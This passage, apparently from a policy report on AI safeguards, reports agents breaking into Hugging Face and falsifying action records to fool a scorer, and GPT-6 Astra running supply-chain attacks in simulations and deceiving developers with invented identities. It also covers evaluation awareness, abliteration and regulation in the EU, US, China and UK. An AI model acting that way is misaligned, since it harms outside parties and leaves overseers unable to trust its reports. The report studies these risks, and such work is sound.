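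The attack is strong evidence that models will use hacking skills against outsiders without being asked, but much weaker evidence that they have lasting aims of their own. Nearly all the agents seem to have wanted a passing score, or to help other agents get one, and OpenAI had trained them to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. Many also showed interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. But the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer, and METR found little reasoning about hiding from people.

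METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced this behaviour. It also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. METR notes that Sol had taken part in the attack and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems just as a criminal would have, so their motive made no difference to the company. But motive helps predict what an agent will do next. An agent pursuing a high score has no obvious reason to continue after its task ends, while one with a long-term goal might wait for a better opportunity.

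AISI found that agents in one of its own cyber tests had also taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, again without its cyber classifiers, took the other two. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

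Tests without safeguards seem especially risky. Developers switch classifiers off to measure what a model can do, because their safety arguments about human misuse require that measurement. If the model then misbehaves, only its own dispositions and the limits on its environment can stop it from causing harm.

### Astra in simulation

After these incidents, AISI looked for similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It gave the model cybersecurity tasks in a world simulated entirely by language models, so that nothing the model did could affect a real system (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI again turned off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt.

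In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other programs depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, the attacks became occasional but didn't stop.

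Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The percentages describe Astra without classifiers in scenarios that AISI designed to provoke this behaviour, so they don't predict how often the public version would attack anyone. Some of the gap between the models may reflect skill, since a weaker model could start an attack and fail to finish it. Astra may also have detected signs that its surroundings were simulated, which could have made it less likely to attack if it treated the scenario as a test, or more likely if it treated the harm as unreal. AISI concludes only that Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

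As at Hugging Face, the model was working on a task people had set. The test therefore shows that Astra was ready to overstep limits to achieve an assigned goal, but it provides little evidence about whether Astra has hidden goals.

### Removing what a misaligned model would need

Some researchers have proposed leaving offensive hacking out of the training data. Many of the methods developers use to contain and monitor agents are computer security measures, and an agent that knew little about hacking would find it harder to get around them.

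Hacking ability is hard to suppress because agents hack mostly with skills that customers pay for. According to AISI's description, quoted by Help Net Security, the Astra models attacked Zero Energy by forming hypotheses, designing experiments, combining what they learned from different systems and building their own tools, all of which a good software engineer does. The example of Opus 5 suggests that a filter for hacking texts would probably leave much of the ability in place. When agents share what they find, a filter would also have to hold back nearly all of them. One agent discovered how to read files on a Hugging Face server, and within hours hundreds had joined the attack.

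Another proposal is to filter texts about how developers oversee AI systems out of the training data, so that a misaligned model wouldn't know what to evade. Few customers would need this knowledge, although safety researchers who use models in their work might. But an agent can learn about its overseers while it works, as the ExploitGym agents did when they read the benchmark's paper.

It is also unclear whether ignorance makes an agent safer. The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer kept them from submitting answers that would have passed, but it was also their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. An agent that knew how OpenAI scored the test would have cheated without attacking Hugging Face.

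Removal makes more sense for narrow knowledge that an agent doesn't need. A coding agent doesn't need advanced virology, so a developer that trained its model with removable modules could run coding agents without the virology module. Customers would lose almost nothing, and a misaligned agent would find it harder to cause a biological catastrophe, provided it couldn't get the same knowledge elsewhere.

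### The case for trained dispositions

If developers can't remove hacking ability, and a completely locked-down agent is of little use, they have to rely partly on training models to behave well. OpenAI calls model alignment its "primary lever", though it also monitors for misaligned behaviour. A good disposition has an advantage over the other safeguards because it is part of the model, so it still works when someone has switched off a classifier or misconfigured a network.

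There is some evidence that this training helps. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports that Astra received less than half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work. The gap was too large to put down to chance. The flagged cases included extracting a credential to read other people's messages and changing a script to get around a safeguard.

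AISI's simulations put the two models in the opposite order:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Runs with a completed supply-chain attack in AISI's simulations | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both results can be right, because OpenAI simulated everyday programming, while AISI set cybersecurity tasks modelled on earlier incidents, where overstepping the limits could look like a way to succeed. Training may have improved Astra's conduct in ordinary work but not in these harder cases. A developer that ran only the coding simulation would have concluded that the newer model was safer in general.

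Tests of disposition also have a weakness that tests of ability can partly avoid. A developer can use fine-tuning to bring out an ability that a model is hiding, but no equally direct method exists for finding out how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. Suppose a trustworthy model always passes a test and an untrustworthy one passes with probability $q$. A developer who thought beforehand that the model was trustworthy with probability $p$ should afterwards believe

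$$P(\text{trustworthy}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}$$

If $p$ is 80%, a pass raises the developer's confidence to 98% when $q$ is 10%, but only to 82% when $q$ is 90%. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them has a high $q$. According to Transformer, Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

The evidence still has some value. The ExploitGym agents misbehaved even though they knew they were being tested, so models don't always hide their faults when they know someone will score them. Astra's requests for permission also suggest that training had changed its behavior, though not by enough.

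Even if the coding figures accurately describe real work, much still depends on other safeguards. Astra's 34 flags amount to about one in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a company that ran a million such tasks could expect around 630 serious cases. It would need monitoring to catch them and access limits to keep any one of them from doing much damage.

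## How laws and codes of practice credit suppression and removal

Removing a capability usually costs a developer more than training the model to refuse. The developer has to filter training data before pretraining, but can add refusals shortly before release. Few companies will choose the more expensive safeguard if regulators give both the same credit or can't tell them apart.

### What a test score rewards

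Suppose a regulator lets developers publish any model that scores below 30% on a test of hazardous biology. The questions have four options, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers, guesses the rest, and refuses a share $r$ of the questions at random, its expected score is

$$s=(1-r)\left(k+\frac{1-k}{4}\right)$$

The two models below are invented. An attacker fine-tunes each of them just enough to remove any refusals, without teaching it any biology.

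| Model | Answers it knows | Questions it refuses | Score as released | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained to refuse | 80% | 70% | 25.5% | 85% |
| B, never learned the subject | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

Both models pass, though only B is safe to publish. If A refused every question, it would score zero and look safer than B. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one of OpenAI's biology tests because it refused every question.

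The regulator could require developers to switch off a model's refusals before testing it for dangerous capabilities. This would reveal knowledge that the model has but refuses to share, but not knowledge suppressed by an unlearning method such as RMU. To detect suppressed knowledge, the regulator would have to require developers to fine-tune the model on the dangerous subject.

### The EU Code of Practice

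The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on this. It requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons and large cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the Act's recitals list a model's release strategy and the possibility of removing its safeguards among the factors that affect systemic risk. Open-source developers are exempt from some paperwork, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the exemption covers only models without systemic risk.

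The Act leaves most of the detail to the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). Independent experts led the drafting of the Code, which was published in July 2025. Companies that sign it have an easier way to show that they comply with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a "presumption of conformity", but the Code's objectives state more cautiously that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

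The Code's chapter on safety and security, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives eight examples of safeguards in Measure 5.1. They include filtering the training data, screening a model's inputs and outputs, fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests, and widening access in stages, for example by holding back the weights at first. The Code doesn't rank these examples by merit, so it doesn't place removal above refusal. Its example of data filtering concerns text that might give a model bad tendencies, such as reasoning that misrepresents how it reached an answer, rather than text that contains dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well on tendencies than on facts, which would make this one of its less promising uses.

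However, the same measure requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. Developers must also take into account how they release the model. Refusal training can meet this standard on a hosted model with good classifiers and monitoring, because customers can't change the weights. On an open-weight model with a dangerous capability, anyone can remove the refusals with little effort, so it is hard to see how they could be robust enough. In practice, the Code therefore favours removal for dangerous open-weight models, because of the robustness requirement rather than the list. The developer has to argue that its safeguards are sufficiently robust, and the regulator judges whether they are.

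The rules on testing deal fairly well with the problem of models A and B. In a full risk assessment, developers must try as hard to draw out a capability as the attackers they are worried about would, and the Code suggests fine-tuning as one method. They must give testers a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering help to find refusals that artificially lower the scores. Their report to the regulator must compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk at full ability. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which should make a run of refusals easy to spot.

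When a developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin in case someone circumvents or deactivates its safeguards. If the risk is too high, the developer may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures do not affect copies of published weights that people already have.

### Gaps in the Code

The strict testing rules apply to the full assessment, which developers must complete before release. Between full assessments, developers can use lighter tests that don't have to meet the same standard. If a developer runs these tests on a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, a rise in dangerous ability could go unnoticed until the next full assessment.

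Refusals could also help a model qualify as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, it must score no higher than the earlier model on short benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The developer can then skip outside evaluation and publishing a summary of its report. The Code requires these benchmarks to follow its general rules on evaluation, so a developer that let refusals lower the score would probably break those rules. But this mistake is most likely to go unnoticed here, because nobody outside the company would have tested the model.

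The Code seems to limit chains of such comparisons. The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have gone through the full assessment. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it was similar to another therefore shouldn't be able to serve as the reference for a third. This partly answers the worry that many small releases, each judged against the last, could add up to a dangerous one, though developers may still disregard "minor increases" in capability.

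The Code's rules on theft use a different baseline, exempting a developer from the security requirements for any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. That makes sense if the two models have similar abilities, because a thief could download the open one instead. But a hosted model might be weaker overall than the best open-weight model and still contain more knowledge of virology, particularly if the open model's developer had filtered that subject out. Read literally, the exemption would still apply, and if someone stole the weights, little more than refusals would protect the virology knowledge.

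A person who strips the safeguards from a published model has few duties under these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and abliteration uses almost none. The company that published the weights therefore remains mainly responsible for foreseeing what people will do with them, if the Act covers the company at all.

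### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these obligations through its AI Office. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, require corrections, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that enforcement starts a year later, in August 2027, for models already on the market when the obligations began in August 2025.

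The office sent its first requests for information before the end of the month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their additional duties. The answers have not been published, so it isn't yet clear whether the office will accept refusals as a safeguard for published weights.

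The EU AI Office could test open-weight models after tampering without a company's cooperation, because anyone can download and fine-tune them. Staffing limits the office more than access does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 in the office's AI safety unit.

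CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that participants at the office's July 2026 meeting with the Code's signatories discussed the clauses on marginal risk in companies' safety frameworks. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the office would allow such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict evidence and procedures. This could matter a great deal for open weights, because developers have relied heavily on comparisons with models that people can already download. Under a strict reading, they would have to show that a model's own risk is acceptable.

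The European Commission's list of signatories to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, though xAI signed only the safety chapter. It doesn't include Meta, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Thinking Machines or Reflection AI, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The EU AI Act binds companies that offer advanced models in the EU whether or not they sign the code, but those that haven't signed can propose their own way of complying.

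Several critics think the rules leave too much to developers, even those that sign. CSET points out that companies set their own limit on acceptable risk, although they have to do so in advance. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use different methods and baselines for biology, which makes their results hard to compare. It also finds that programmes for vetted users, who often get looser safeguards, receive less consistent attention than public releases. A developer could therefore have thorough evidence for a public version that refuses requests but much less for a vetted-user version that answers them.

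Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies make consequential decisions about what counts as safe and when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public classification of these decisions that would leave companies free to choose as they like. Applied to safeguards, it could show whether a model scored low because it refused, how long the testers spent on fine-tuning, and what data they used, which would be enough to distinguish model A from model B.

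The European Commission's later guidance deals mostly with other matters. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers who inside a company is responsible for risk, and *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside testers. Independent testers would help with the problem if they can test an altered copy as well as the finished product.

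### American state laws and federal guidance

American laws focus more on whether companies do what they have promised than on the safeguards themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

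Under SB 53, a developer can rely on refusals or filter its training data, as long as it describes the safeguard truthfully and applies it. The law does not require testing after tampering, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company would therefore be taking a legal risk if it presented model A's score as proof that the model lacked the knowledge.

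Its definition of catastrophic risk unusually excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots). A developer can therefore discount the risk from information found in a textbook, but not from information available only through another company's open-weight model. This prevents developers from using each model release to justify the next, at least for information. It may help less with skills such as finding software flaws, which a user can't look up in a book.

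New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe how they test whether someone could modify a model in a way that increases the risk of critical harm. It would also have banned them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The governor negotiated amendments that made the law much more like California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. These amendments removed a rule that would have discouraged developers from relying on refusals in open-weight models.

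An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms from both the original model and its modified copies. The duty would have passed to someone else only after fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million and used at least $3\times10^{25}$ operations. The original developer would therefore still have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms from a copy that someone had abliterated for $5, which would have been a strong reason to remove a capability or not to publish the weights. Open-weight developers objected that they would have to answer for other people's changes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest models without considering where people used them.

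NIST, the federal standards agency, has drafted voluntary guidance on misuse, AI 800-1. The second draft, from January 2025, recommends that developers work out who might misuse a model, measure the risk, and have suitable safeguards in place before release. It leaves the choice of safeguard to the developer. After complaints that the first draft suited hosted models better than open ones, NIST gave more attention to marginal risk and open models in the second. The guidance also notes that developers have few ways to undo a release once the weights are widely available.

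| Instrument | Status | Main requirement | Modified copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Show that risks are acceptable and safeguards robust | Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, to a degree that depends on the release |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No test prescribed |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much like SB 53 | The 2025 version asked about modification |
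| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The original developer stayed responsible unless the changes were very large |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary draft | Manage misuse risk before release | Developer to consider that weights can't be recalled |

At the federal level, companies still mostly regulate themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a voluntary accord of September 2026 that relies on independent audits and internal controls. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. They also promised controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Those controls address the danger from OpenAI's agents in July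 better than the danger from an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards, which runs on computers the developer doesn't control.

### Refusal rates in China and safeguard tests in Britain

China's rules come closest to rewarding refusal directly. A national standard for generative AI services, in effect since November 2025, has companies test their models on questions the models should refuse. A model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions that it should answer, so a model that refuses everything fails. The questions mostly concern political content, discrimination and other material that Chinese law restricts, and few concern weapons.

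Under the standard, companies should also filter training data, rejecting any source of text if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. China's voluntary *AI Safety Governance Framework* recommends keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. Chinese policy includes a form of removal, but the numerical test for the finished model measures refusal. These requirements apply to services for the public in China, so they do little about copies of GLM-5.3 that people abroad have downloaded and altered.

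Britain has no comparable law. In early 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. Under them, a developer is meant to state what its safeguards must achieve, explain how they work, collect evidence that they do, and keep checking after release. The developer may choose any safeguard. This resembles a safety case and has the same main weakness, which is that the result depends on which attackers the developer considers. If the developer of an open-weight model considered only attackers who type prompts rather than modify the weights, the model's refusals could look quite effective.

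### Stripped models and export controls

In late April 2026, terrorism researchers demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. WXXI News reports that Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available some of the software was. Congress has not yet settled on a remedy. A Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release, with tests at least as demanding as the jailbreaks people are likely to use. Such tests would suit hosted models well, but for models with published weights they would also have to include changes to the weights.

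People also have lawful reasons to use models without refusals. Police can use them to simulate attacks and security researchers can use them to study malicious code, so a ban on altered models would also affect defenders. More broadly, Weidmann, who wrote the popular abliteration tool, thinks that existing power would become entrenched if only the powerful had unrestricted models. He is working to keep his tool available even if platforms take altered models down.

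Export controls would act earlier, on the developer. In June 2026, an export control order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, from the Commerce Department, required a licence for access by any foreign person, which showed that the government was willing to treat access to a hosted model as an export. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work for open weights, but "only at the right chokepoints".

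For open weights, a control on the model itself has to take effect before publication, because American export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can already obtain. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted open ones, and the government withdrew it that May. To control publication, officials would have to forbid a company to post the weights, which would probably lead to a court challenge on free speech grounds. American courts heard similar arguments about encryption software in the 1990s.

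The best argument for such a control is that publication is irreversible, and a licence requirement would make the developer prove its case before publishing. This argument is most persuasive for a model that is clearly more capable than every open-weight model.

The main argument against a control on American publishers is that many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Such a control wouldn't have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3 or Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3. It might also leave defenders more dependent on those models, as Hugging Face was when it investigated the July intrusion with GLM-5.2. The US government can try to slow foreign developers by restricting the chips they train on, but this affects all their models, dangerous or not. Abliteration needs so little computing that no chip control could prevent it.

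Export controls also apply regardless of how a developer made its model safe. The order to Anthropic covered Fable, which had strict classifiers, as well as Mythos. A licensing system could do better if officials granted licences more readily for models that had lost a dangerous capability, but they would need a test to show that the capability was gone.

### Should the law require tests after tampering?

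Most of these instruments set a goal and let developers choose how to reach it. The Code accepts any method that gets equal or better results, and it encourages developers to find precise ones, such as methods that reduce biological risks while preserving useful medical capabilities. There is a good case for this flexibility because research on safeguards moves quickly. A law that required a particular tamper-resistance method in 2024 might well have required TAR, which reduces general ability too much and has since performed poorly. A fixed test can also lead developers to build defences that, like Booster, withstand only the weak attack they were tuned against.

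A general goal works best when regulators can observe whether a company has met it, as they can by counting road deaths or measuring smoke from a factory. They can't wait for a biological attack to learn whether a safeguard was good enough, so they have to rely on tests. If the developer decides what those tests include, it can leave out an attack that would defeat its safeguard.

The choice of attack largely determines which safeguards get credit. The table summarises what the experiments on biology suggest for published weights.

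| What testers do to the model | Refusal training | Unlearning | Thorough data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Credit | Credit | Credit |
| Remove the refusals | None | Credit | Credit |
| Fine-tune briefly on related text | None | Little | Some |
| Fine-tune on the missing text at length | None | None | Little |
| Supply the relevant documents in the prompt | None | Uncertain | Little |

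A regulator that requires only the second row will encourage unlearning, which is cheaper than filtering and much easier to reverse. If it requires the fourth, which assumes the strongest attacker, even a carefully filtered model may fail, and developers will have little reason to filter. A better rule would have developers report results for several attackers, from a hobbyist with a free abliteration tool to a team with specialist data. Developers would then get credit for filtering that stops the hobbyist without having to claim that it stops the team.

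Small developers worry about the cost of tampering tests. The computing for abliteration or a modest fine-tuning run is cheap, but expert time costs far more. The Code suggests that a tester should have a doctorate, three years of relevant work or similar experience, and it considers 20 working days suitable for most evaluations. A university group could hardly match the budget of the million-dollar attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study. The Code lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for help and submit less detailed reports. A regulator could lower the cost further by running the tests itself and by exempting models too weak to be dangerous even when altered.

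The bigger problem for open developers would be failing the test. In biology they could try to pass by filtering training data, at least against attackers without much expertise. In hacking they have no comparable remedy, because the dangerous skill is so close to ordinary programming. A strict test after tampering would therefore limit how capable an open-weight coding model may be. Opponents are right that this is a much bigger decision than a testing requirement appears to be. Legislators should make it openly rather than leave it to the details of a test, either by setting a level of cyber capability above which nobody may publish weights or by accepting the risk and spending more on defence.

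The case for mandatory tampering tests is weaker for hosted models. Outsiders can't alter the weights unless they steal them or the company sells fine-tuning, so regulators would learn more from testing jailbreaks, account checks and how quickly the company fixes flaws. They would still need test results from a version without safeguards to judge how closely to examine the company's classifiers and its security against theft.
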